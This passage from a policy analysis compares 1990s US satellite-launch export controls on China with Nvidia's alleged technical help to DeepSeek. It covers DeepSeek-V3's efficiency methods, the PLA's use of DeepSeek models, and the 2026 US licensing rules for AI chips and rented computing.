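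The link to missiles is weaker still. In May 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that China had put American technology into its deployed intercontinental missiles, though it warned that any such use might not become visible for years. It thought help from other foreign sources probably mattered more, but concluded that the information would let China improve its missiles. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists noted that Long March rockets are longer than the CSS-4 and carry bigger nose cones, so they undergo different stresses. His argument casts more doubt on the importance of Hughes's advice on fairings than on the value of a general method of diagnosis.

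Independent scholars also criticised the Cox Report's standards of evidence. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found factual errors and weakly supported inferences, and thought the Cox Report exaggerated how much alleged American transfers had sped up the development of one Chinese missile. They complained that its chapters on nuclear weapons never made clear how much China had learned by itself. The same question remains open for the rockets, because no public record allows a comparison of how Chinese missile engineers investigated failures before and after 1996.

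### Licences, plans and monitors

By the late 1990s the United States relied on three main controls over technical help at foreign launches. A technical assistance agreement defined what a company could discuss with its foreign partner. A technology control plan set out how the company would stay within those limits, for example by naming the staff who could attend meetings and describing how they would guard documents and equipment. Government monitors from the Defense Department attended technical meetings and launches to check that the company followed the rules.

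Helpful questions are harder for a monitor to police than forbidden drawings, which are easy to notice. Asking why a sensor reading stayed flat, for example, can redirect an investigation without revealing any controlled fact. Loral apparently understood this. On 3 April 1996, shortly before the review began, it proposed licence terms for two other launches that would bar its staff from commenting or asking questions during any failure analysis. Such a rule would prevent most accidental teaching but make the company nearly useless as an independent reviewer.

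Defense Department monitoring depended on State Department licences, so nobody from the department monitored three launches of Hughes satellites in 1995 and 1996 that did not need one. A Defense official said he knew of no transfer at those launches that had helped China's missiles or military satellites, and Hughes said its own security had worked, but without a monitor there, officials had little independent way to check. Senator Jon Kyl said that technical meetings before the launches of three other satellites had also gone unmonitored. Some experts considered meetings a greater risk than launches. The Intelsat 708 review supports their view, since a monitor who stayed at the launch site would have missed it.

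Monitors also needed support from their superiors. Al Coates, an Air Force officer who monitored launches in China until he resigned in 1998, said Hughes employees often discussed sensitive matters carelessly. He said he had reported security problems to the Pentagon and received no response.

In 1998 Congress passed a law tightening the system. It returned the licensing of commercial satellites, which had moved to the Commerce Department in 1996, to the State Department from 15 March 1999. It also required a licence for any investigation of a failed launch, with exceptions for launches by close allies, and required intelligence agencies to review applications. The Defense Department set out to hire 39 engineers and other staff to review licences and monitor launches, with the companies paying for the monitoring. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted monitors to be able to suspend launch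 work. The Cox Committee wanted them to log all information they cleared for China, which would have given later investigators a record to check.

There was little chance to test the new system in China. Kan reports that China had no commercial satellite launches between 2000 and October 2003, and that from September 2001 US sanctions over its missile exports effectively stopped American satellites from going there.

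The government settled with the companies instead of taking them to court. In January 2002 Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement, with $14 million as a fine and at least $6 million for better export compliance, without admitting or denying the charges. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigation. In December 2002 the State Department charged Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, with 123 violations. They settled for $32 million in March 2003, acknowledging that help to a launch operator could aid missile development. The settlements did not establish whether any Chinese missile had improved, and the government did not need to prove it, because giving the help without a licence was itself the offence.

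The stricter controls may have cost American industry a good deal of business. The Satellite Industry Association blamed them for $1.2 billion in lost potential revenue and more than 1,000 lost jobs in California. It said American companies won 19 orders for large communications satellites in 1997, or 76% of the American and European total, but only 13, or 45%, in 2000. Those shares imply that total orders rose from about 25 to 29, so a shrinking market doesn't explain the decline. But the controls took effect only in March 1999, and Lamb notes that American companies also faced new foreign competitors, unfavourable exchange rates and European governments that supported their own space industries.

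Lamb nevertheless concludes that the controls did more harm than good. The State Department applied them to satellite components and even to some basic research, regardless of the destination or whether foreign companies sold the same thing. He argues that this weakened the suppliers that the American armed forces rely on and made military satellite programmes more dependent on foreign companies.

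## Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek

The closest AI counterpart to the Intelsat 708 review is Nvidia's help to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trains language models. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to the US Commerce Secretary on 28 January 2026 that, according to Nvidia's own records, its staff had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently. He added that the Chinese military was now using DeepSeek's models. As with the rockets, it is hard to tell how much difference the advice made. The case illustrates how vendor support could indirectly transfer capability, but it is not an example of a failed firewall, because DeepSeek was an ordinary commercial customer and not a monitored deployment.

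### What the records establish

The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. Moolenaar quotes only fragments of them and surrounds these with his own conclusions.

| Subject | Words quoted from Nvidia | What Moolenaar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" | Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek achieve major efficiency gains this way |
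| Computing used | "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training" | Nvidia's support let DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from H800 chips, which undermined export controls |
| Distribution | "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM" | Nvidia made DeepSeek's models easier to run and adopt worldwide |

Moolenaar attributes the statement about Nvidia's staff to the records but puts it in his own words. The claims about export controls and worldwide adoption are his inferences.

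The quotation about GPU hours proves little about Nvidia's role. DeepSeek had published this exact sentence when it released V3 in December 2024, and Willison soon discussed the figure in *DeepSeek v3*. The Nvidia employee who wrote it down may have copied DeepSeek's claim. DeepSeek's engineers also use "co-design" for their own work, so the term doesn't show who did the designing. Better evidence would be a record of which Nvidia engineers worked on the run, what they changed, and how fast it went before and after those changes.

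The plan to distribute DeepSeek's R1 model was public. Nvidia announced a NIM for R1 on its website. A NIM is a ready-made package that lets a business run a model on Nvidia's chips. Distribution came after DeepSeek had trained the model, so it could not have contributed to the training gains.

Moolenaar moves between two DeepSeek models in the letter. V3 is a general language model, and R1, released a month later, is V3 with further training to reason through problems step by step. He introduces the records as evidence of how Nvidia helped DeepSeek improve R1, but the GPU hours are for V3. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) then also linked the co-design phrase to R1. Because R1 was built from V3, anything that made V3 cheaper to train also lowered the cost of making R1. But none of the quoted words explain how DeepSeek taught R1 to reason,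 which was the model's main novelty.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek fitted the model to the chips it had. Most of the saving came from using only part of the model at a time.

Many language models use all their weights for every token. V3 is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that much of it consists of many small networks called experts. V3 selects eight experts for each token and also uses one that is shared by all tokens. It has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, for any one token. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its weights.

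DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen-bit ones. An eight-bit number takes half the memory, and Nvidia's H800 can multiply such numbers up to twice as fast. But eight bits can represent at most 256 values, so the chip has to round heavily, and the errors can build up until training fails. DeepSeek reduced the errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately, so that one very large number didn't push all the others towards zero. It also kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision.

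A mixture-of-experts model creates a lot of network traffic because the experts are on different chips, and each token's data has to travel to them and back. DeepSeek hid much of the delay by splitting the work into two batches. While the chips calculate with one batch, the network moves data for the other. If calculation takes 6 milliseconds and communication takes 4, doing them in turn takes 10 milliseconds, but overlapping them takes about 6.

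Link speed matters a great deal here. Zhao and colleagues calculate that when V3 is answering users, a round trip to the experts takes about 121 microseconds over their network, but would take under 7 microseconds over the connections in Nvidia's GB200 system. The H800 was at a particular disadvantage because Nvidia had slowed its connections to other chips to comply with earlier US export limits.

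Another technique mainly helps after training. As a model processes text, it stores data about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again. DeepSeek compressed this data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama.

### How much could Nvidia have added?

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in 2.788 million GPU hours, which works out to just under 57 days. This covers the final training run but not the earlier experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares that total with the 30.84 million GPU hours Meta used for Llama 3.1, on better chips and for similar or worse results, but notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

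Those doubts partly concern how many chips DeepSeek had. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* had publicised a claim that the company had used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and might have evaded export controls to get some of them. Both figures could be right, since a company with 60,000 chips can train one model on 2,048 of them.

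If DeepSeek's figures are accurate, V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at 250 billion operations each. Divided by its GPU hours, that is roughly 370 trillion operations a second per chip. The same calculation for Llama, with 15 trillion tokens, gives about 330 trillion. DeepSeek therefore got only about 10% more operations per second from each chip than Meta did. Nearly all of the elevenfold difference in GPU hours comes from V3 needing about a tenth as many operations per token.

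This makes it unlikely that Nvidia's tuning explains most of the saving. DeepSeek had already used a mixture of experts in its previous model, V2, and other researchers had published the basic idea years earlier. "Co-design" could mean that Nvidia advised on the model's architecture as well as on the code that ran it, but Moolenaar gives no example.

Still, Nvidia's help could have mattered. A mixture-of-experts model reduces computation in theory, but much of that saving is lost if chips sit idle waiting for the network. DeepSeek matched Meta's speed per chip on hardware with slower links, partly by using eight-bit arithmetic. Nvidia designed the chip, so it would be a natural source of advice on both the network delays and the eight-bit arithmetic.

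The table shows how long the run would have taken without Nvidia's help, for several assumed sizes of its effect.

| Speed-up from Nvidia's help | GPU hours without it | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 57 |
| 25% | 3.5 million | 71 |
| 57% | 4.4 million | 89 |
| 100% | 5.6 million | 113 |

Patel and Nishball measured the 57% gain from most of a year of improvements to Nvidia's software. This probably overstates the effect of Nvidia's individual help to DeepSeek, which could have obtained ordinary software updates without it. Even if that help had doubled training speed, DeepSeek could have trained V3 without it in less than four months, using under a fifth of Llama's GPU hours.

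The calculation leaves out the experiments before the final run. Faster experiments would have let DeepSeek test more ideas, and good advice might have saved weeks by preventing a failed run. Nobody outside the two companies has published enough to estimate either effect.

### How the models reached the military

Moolenaar relies partly on research published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) examines notices on a purchasing website run by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Over six months, it found dozens that explicitly asked for tools using DeepSeek's models. The site carries about 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of the military's purchasing.

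Private companies won most of the contracts. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest, builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips. DeepSeek releases its models' weights for anyone to download, so a contractor can adapt them and install them on a closed military network without DeepSeek's cooperation or knowledge. The notices are therefore good evidence that the PLA wants tools built on these models, but weak evidence that DeepSeek supplies the PLA.

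DeepSeek may also have a direct relationship with China's military. US officials believe the company is aiding it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. If they are right, DeepSeek's staff could pass on skills, including anything they had learned from Nvidia, as well as weights. The purchasing notices can't confirm this or rule it out.

The known military uses of DeepSeek range from office work to weapons research. Moolenaar mentions military hospitals and mobilisation-planning units, citing a Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief on the PLA's use of DeepSeek for "non-combat duties" (FDD, 2025). In that brief, the foundation recommended that the Pentagon review whether to designate DeepSeek a Chinese military company. Cheung and Lau quote a senior designer of Chinese fighter aircraft who said his team was using DeepSeek for research. Military researchers have proposed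 using it in drones and electronic warfare, but these proposals don't show that the PLA has fielded such systems.

Some Chinese military experts doubt that the models are ready. Researchers have reported dangerous tactical suggestions, uneven response times and tests too small to be reliable. Experts at an artillery academy considered R1 too large for small drones and V3 more compact. But the full versions of V3 and R1 are the same size, so the experts were either comparing other variants or had misunderstood the models. Cheung and Lau say the military is still at an early stage of adopting DeepSeek.

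Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that the PLA very likely uses models from Meta and other foreign developers in intelligence work, alongside several Chinese ones, so it does not depend on DeepSeek for open models. A supplier that helps even an American company such as Meta train an openly released model may therefore end up helping the PLA.

Nvidia's advice is less closely linked to these military tools than DeepSeek's design is. PLA researchers value DeepSeek because it needs less computing power and can run on less advanced Chinese chips. Its mixture of experts and compressed storage of earlier tokens keep that advantage on any hardware, but code that Nvidia's engineers had tuned for an H800 would have to be rewritten to run on a Huawei chip. Nvidia probably helped the military mainly to the extent that it helped DeepSeek release a better model or release it sooner.

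### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia answered that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, with millions left over. It argued that the Chinese military depending on American technology would make no more sense than the American military using Chinese technology. Channels TV's *Nvidia AI Tech Powering China’s Military* (2026) reports that Nvidia also complained that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors. In Nvidia's view, America should want its companies to compete for "vetted and approved" commercial business, because this protects national security, creates jobs and preserves the country's lead in AI.

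In a statement that Moolenaar quotes, Nvidia had also given commercial reasons for its relationship with DeepSeek, saying the purpose was to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve Nvidia's products. A demanding customer can show a chipmaker where its hardware and software are slow, and Nvidia's chips become more attractive to other buyers when more models run well on them. On this account, Nvidia was helping DeepSeek as it would any important developer. Moolenaar calls the help "standard technical support" and accepts that no public record at the time identified DeepSeek as a military contractor.

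Shanxi 100 Trust's use of Huawei hardware supports part of Nvidia's reply, since it shows that at least some military buyers can manage without American chips. But Cheung and Lau list limited computing power and a shortage of training chips among the problems China still has to solve. Both can be true if the military has enough chips to run models but developers lack the better ones needed to train them.

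The reply also leaves the main question open because, as 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be 'nonsensical'* points out, Nvidia did not directly address the alleged technical help. Even if the Chinese military never buys an American chip, it can benefit from a model that American advice helped to produce. An efficient model is most useful to a military that has only weaker domestic chips.

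Nearly a year later, on 1 December 2026, the committee interviewed Jensen Huang, who was chief executive when Nvidia helped DeepSeek. It interviewed the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. In a statement, *Moolenaar* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairman alleged that the two men gave different accounts of the Chinese military's use of Nvidia's chips. He did not explain the differences or mention DeepSeek, so the January letter remains the main public source on Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek.

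### A customer nobody was monitoring

Nvidia designed the H800 chip for China and sold it there before the United States restricted it in 2023. No public evidence suggests that outside inspectors checked DeepSeek's data centre, or that DeepSeek had promised to keep its models away from the military. Nvidia therefore had no separation between monitored and unmonitored work to maintain.

Moolenaar nevertheless treats the case as a warning about the newer H200 rule, which requires exporters to certify that their chips won't serve military users. He concludes that sales to apparently civilian Chinese customers will "inevitably" break such restrictions, because companies in China must cooperate with the state. His concern is reasonable, since a civilian company could let the military use its chips directly, but the downloads aren't an example of that. When a contractor copies DeepSeek's weights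 onto Huawei computers, the military gains a model but no access to DeepSeek's Nvidia chips.

The downloads point to a different weakness. A supplier could check its customer thoroughly and correctly find no military ties, yet the military could still use whatever the customer later released. A monitored site would have the same problem if its licence covered the chips but not the release of model weights.

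### Publication gave everyone the gains

DeepSeek published its methods as well as its weights. Zhao and colleagues offer their account as a "practical blueprint" for other designers. They also refer to profiling data that DeepSeek has made public, with timings that show how calculation and communication overlap. An engineer can study those timings to see how DeepSeek kept its chips busy, without meeting anyone from DeepSeek or Nvidia. Although the publications can't convey all the judgement that comes from running a large cluster, a skilled team can use them to build on DeepSeek's finished work.

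Software from other developers runs all of the finished V3 model on a server costing about $10,000, at nearly 20 tokens a second. That would be slow for a business with many customers, but fast enough for one analyst.

Publishing a fix also lets American companies, universities and rival Chinese developers use it, whereas a fix that an engineer privately carries to an unmonitored site helps only that programme. If everyone becomes 25% more efficient, the unmonitored programme improves without gaining on its rivals, because a developer with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective computing power.

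A shared improvement can still bring a smaller programme to a level it could not otherwise reach. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites V3 as evidence that even effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. But it also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on advanced chips. Efficient methods reduced DeepSeek's need for chips but did not remove it.

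A method is much harder to control once its owner has published it. The American rule on nuclear help exempts public information, and the suppliers' 1978 guidelines excluded such information from their definition of technology. Under a similar exemption for AI, a customer could publish lessons from a vendor's private advice in a paper, making them available to its own government's unmonitored programme. Preventing this would require limits on what the customer may publish, which would also keep useful research from everyone else.

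An openly released model may replace some of the vendor's help. Nvidia's *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes how the company's engineers had R1 write kernels for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate each token to others. A checking program tested each attempt on an H100 and gave R1 a new prompt. After 15 minutes, R1 had produced an improved kernel, and some of its kernels were better than those of skilled engineers. On a standard set of programming problems, the method produced numerically correct kernels for all of the easiest group and 96% of the next, though a correct kernel isn't necessarily fast. Anyone with R1, the hardware to run it and an H100 for testing could repeat the experiment without contacting Nvidia or DeepSeek.

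## US licences for AI chips used by Chinese companies

Nobody monitored DeepSeek's use of Nvidia's chips. Since January 2026, however, the United States has been willing to license some advanced chips for China if the buyer restricts who uses them. A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. The published conditions cover the chips and their users but hardly cover what the vendor's engineers may teach. An older rule on "support" covers teaching, but only when an American knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

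### Buying chips for use in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials judge applications for some chips case by case. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

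The new policy applies only to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its own data centre in a third country, officials still apply a presumption of denial. The company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Jakarta.

To get a case-by-case review, the exporter must make nine certifications. The ones that deal with the customer and the chips work as follows.

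**Non-military use.** The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence uses or users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. Blacklisted companies may not take part in the sale, and neither they nor military users may have remote access to the chips. This condition covers the exported chips but not chips the buyer already owns.

**Customer screening.** The exporter obtains a description of how the site will screen its own customers and sends it to BIS. BIS refers to "rigorous" checks in its introduction to the rule, but the certification sets no minimum standard for them.

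If the site will rent out computing power to remote users, the exporter lists the intended renters that are located, or have their headquarters or parent company, in China or seven other places. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly every customer. BIS can compare the names with its blacklists, but the certification does not require updates to the list when new customers arrive.

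**Model weights and trained algorithms.** If the site rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that neither the site nor its renters will transfer weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. The site and its renters must also not give a military or blacklisted party remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained" on the chips, which presumably means a model.

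This condition comes closest to addressing the problem that DeepSeek's downloads raised, since publishing weights would transfer them to users whom no licence could name. But it is written for sites that sell computing as a service, so a developer that buys chips only for its own training could argue that the condition does not apply, and then publish the model. The condition also does not cover any model that the company trains on other chips with methods it learned at the licensed site.

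The exporter describes how the buyer will physically secure the site. Good security makes chips harder to steal, but employees who leave still take their knowledge with them.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. The laboratory cannot have any financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Because the test happens before export, it can catch overpowered chips but not misuse or later gains from better software.

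The other certifications mostly protect American buyers. Exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need, and the amount of a product shipped to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured in total processing performance (TPP).

BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not provide for regular inspections or an independent auditor at the Chinese site. A site licensed under the rule is therefore monitored only in a loose sense, with far less supervision than the weather computers of the 1990s had.

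### No published limit on engineering help

None of the nine certifications mentions the vendor's engineers. An exporter could ship H200s to a civilian customer, keep a team at the site for a year to speed up the customer's training runs, and still comply with all nine. The supercomputer licences of about 2001, by contrast, could require the vendor to do all maintenance and to withhold the operating system's source code from the customer.

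Officials can add conditions to individual export licences, which are normally confidential, so some licences may restrict support even though the rule doesn't. According to testimony, Chinese buyers have commented on draft conditions. Consulting buyers is useful because only they know which terms their sites can meet, but it also lets them object to the conditions that would hurt them most, which would probably include a limit on engineering help.

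General export law already restricts some conversations. A training presentation by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI (2026), lists telephone calls, computer access, training sessions and factory tours among the ways a company can release controlled technology to a foreigner. A vendor's engineer may therefore need a licence to explain controlled details of a chip's design to a foreigner by telephone, just as she might to send the drawings.

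But the restriction depends on what the information is, not on how useful it is. An engineer who advises a customer to run a job on neighbouring machines explains how to use the customer's own equipment and reveals little or nothing about how Nvidia makes chips. Such advice probably needs no licence under this restriction, even though it can increase computing output as much as thousands of extra chips would.

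BIS mentioned servicing in guidance of 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that genuine data-centre operators who already had advanced chips, and otherwise followed the regulations, did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing them "until further notice". Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the guidance in the same way. Replacing a failed chip would surely count as servicing, but it is less clear that making a training run a quarter faster would.

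### The rule on American support

Section 744.6 of the US export regulations comes closest to covering vendor support. It restricts what "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and American companies, among others) may do to support certain foreign activities, even if no American product is involved. The activities include work on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in countries such as China. Services count as support, so an engineer can break the rule without shipping anything.

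In a policy statement of 13 May 2025, BIS (2025) explained how this and related rules might apply to training AI models. It was concerned with companies based in the "D:5" countries, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, and in Macau. Three activities could require a licence:

- exporting advanced chips to a data centre that will train models for such companies;
- transferring chips that a data centre already has to someone who will use them for that purpose;
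- providing support, or performing "any contract, service, or employment", that may assist such training.

The third is broad enough to include fault diagnosis, tuning, design advice and teaching. But for all three, the statement requires a licence only when there is "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing only that a customer is Chinese does not meet that condition. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) interprets the statement as making the customer's nationality a red flag that should lead the vendor to ask more questions.

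The two rules treat ordinary military work differently. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model to schedule army lorries, and an American engineer who knows the model's purpose helps to tune the training run. The company could not lawfully use chips sold under the January rule, because the exporter has certified that they are not for any military use. If the company used Huawei chips instead, the engineer's help might need no licence, because scheduling lorries is neither military intelligence nor work on weapons of mass destruction.

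The definition of a US person leaves another gap. The rule may not reach local engineers at a vendor's foreign subsidiary who are not US persons, if they give the advice without American colleagues.

The May 2025 statement probably still stands. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that it had never enforced. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the provisions rescinded with it, and the statement is not among them. Even if the statement were withdrawn, section 744.6 would remain in force, because the statement was guidance and not a regulation, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes.

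BIS has a precedent for a stricter rule. The same section restricts Americans who service equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, whether or not they know of any military use. A similar rule for large AI training runs would cover tuning without requiring anyone to predict what the finished model will do, but it would also stop a great deal of harmless commercial help.

### When the military link appears later

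Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind" by avoiding inconvenient facts. A vendor that sees signs of a customer's intelligence contract therefore can't avoid the rule by choosing not to look further.

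A test based on what the vendor knows works badly when the military use comes after the help. Suppose a vendor's engineer spends March improving a civilian developer's training run. The developer releases its model in September, and the following January a contractor adapts the model for military intelligence. The engineer's help was lawful in March, and the contractor's later choice does not change that. The vendor may need a licence for any further help, but the developer keeps what it has already learned. Reports of DeepSeek's military links likewise appeared only after Nvidia had helped it.

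BIS can act before a company has such knowledge by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company alone. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic such a letter in June 2026 for its Mythos and Fable models. One legal basis for the letter was a provision on "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence. Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and disabled the models for everyone.

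Section 744.6 allows similar letters about support. A chip vendor would find one much easier to obey than Anthropic did, because it could recall its engineers from the named customer. Officials would still need a reason to suspect that customer, and the letter would affect only future visits.

### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips seemed free to rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to customers in China. BIS (2026) says the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get round the limits on shipping chips.

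A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to chips with a combined TPP ("aggregate TPP") of more than 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it notably low, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export as a small order without a licence.

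A site just under the limit could still carry out a large training run. With 750 comparable chips, DeepSeek could have completed V3's final training run in about five months.

Tuning doesn't change this count, because TPP measures a chip's peak performance, not the useful work it does. If a vendor's engineer makes a 750-chip site 25% more productive, the site does the work of nearly 940 chips but stays below the threshold. A regulator could count useful work instead, but would need detailed logs from every site, and an operator could stay under the limit by running its chips badly.

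The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two sites that each give Chinese customers 8 million TPP would exceed the limit only if they were linked. Separating the sites prevents a customer from combining their chips in one large training run, but a customer who learns a better configuration at one site can still use it at the other.

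The rule deals with later changes of use much better than the support rule does. If a data centre installs chips for local customers and starts renting them to a Chinese company a year later, the operator needs permission once it crosses the threshold. BIS treats the change as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved and the operator may have had no part in importing them. Suppliers must warn their customers about this in advance. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS can hold an operator responsible because somebody always possesses the chips, whereas nobody is in a comparable position to answer for advice given a year ago.

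Suppliers must also ask who owns the data centre's customers. If the operator can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before selling, and WilmerHale reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a violation. Like the nuclear suppliers' presumption about copied plants, this presumption means officials don't have to prove what someone knew, but a chip supplier can still resolve the doubt with better information.

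Jones Day adds that the rule covers rented computing power used to train models for Chinese companies, or to supply models to them. A developer in Europe could therefore trigger it by training a model for a customer in Beijing. At the same time, BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's separate export control on model weights, so it now controls the computing power used to train a model more tightly than the export of the finished weights.

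The licence requirement does not apply to computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese company could run such a system on thousands of rented chips, with a vendor's engineers helping to keep the chips in use. Recommenders and language models are quite different, but both need fast communication between chips, so some of the skill the company gained would probably carry over to language models.

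### Tuning under the November rule

The November rule covers "associated software and technology" as well as chips and servers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In export law, "technology" broadly means the information needed to develop, make or use a product, and can include repair information. A vendor may therefore need a licence to send controlled software or repair data to a data centre above the threshold, as well as a licence for the chips.

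The National Law Review's detailed account of the new section does not mention repair, tuning or advice as activities that need a licence in themselves. The requirement applies to exports or transfers of listed items, and an engineer who suggests a better way to divide a customer's training job may not transfer any. The rule therefore seems to cover some of the files and manuals that accompany vendor support, but not the engineer's general skill.

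BIS reviews applications under the new section one at a time, so it could allow a data centre to serve Chinese customers on condition that the vendor only repairs the equipment and does not tune the customers' training runs. This condition would apply only to data centres that needed a licence, so a vendor could still freely tune training runs at a 700-chip site.

### Does BIS have the authority?

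Lawyers dispute whether BIS may regulate rented computing power. The agency previously advised that a company renting out computing power is not exporting anything, because it sends the customer no product, software or technology. WilmerHale calls the rule a significant exception to that advice and doubts whether existing law supports all of it.

BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer power over cloud services. Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had the power, but its support for the bill doesn't show that it lacked the power, since an agency may want Congress to confirm a power it already has.

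BIS's best argument is that it still regulates the chips. Its regulations already treated a change in a product's use or user as a transfer, and a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies has changed how its chips are used. The argument is weaker when the operator is foreign, bought the chips lawfully and is selling only a service. It would be even weaker for a rule on engineering advice, because the advice may concern chips whose use has not changed, or chips that were never American. Such a rule would need to rest on the government's power over US persons.

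The argument over past rentals could affect vendor support more directly. BIS says that its 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered some rented computing, including cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's capacity. The "Toaster" article mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some chips now in Southeast Asia left the United States illegally. The regulations forbid companies to proceed with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred, so a vendor that knew about the illegal export could break the law just by repairing those chips.

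### Approvals and a reported purchase

US officials approved about 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. Approval allows a sale but does not mean the chips arrived. Some approvals may not have carried the conditions of the January rule, because the period began before it took effect. If all the chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, more than 1,100 times the threshold that BIS later set for rented computing abroad.

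The two policies have some logic in common, although that comparison makes them look contradictory. Both allow officials to approve a sale or rental after reviewing the particular user, and 880,000 chips spread over many companies are different from the same number in one place. Still, BIS now requires a licence for Chinese companies to rent the equivalent of 750 chips in Malaysia, partly because it fears they will train advanced models on them. Chinese buyers could also train such models on H200s in China.

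A blacklisted university has also reportedly bought chips. Exporters must certify that no blacklisted party is involved in a sale under the January rule, so if the university bought chips sold under that rule, somebody gave a false assurance or failed to check. If it bought them from a smuggler or had older stock, the purchase is little evidence about the new licences. Either way, it would be a case of diversion, and not evidence of what Nvidia's engineers had taught anyone.

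With approvals on this scale, vendor support could considerably strengthen unmonitored programmes. Suppose that all 880,000 chips arrived, that unmonitored programmes had an equal number of comparable chips, and that tuning raised output by 25%, with 60% of the gain carrying over to them. The unmonitored programmes would gain the equivalent of 132,000 chips. These assumptions are all generous, but even a tenth of that gain would be more than six times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

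### Would sales keep China dependent?

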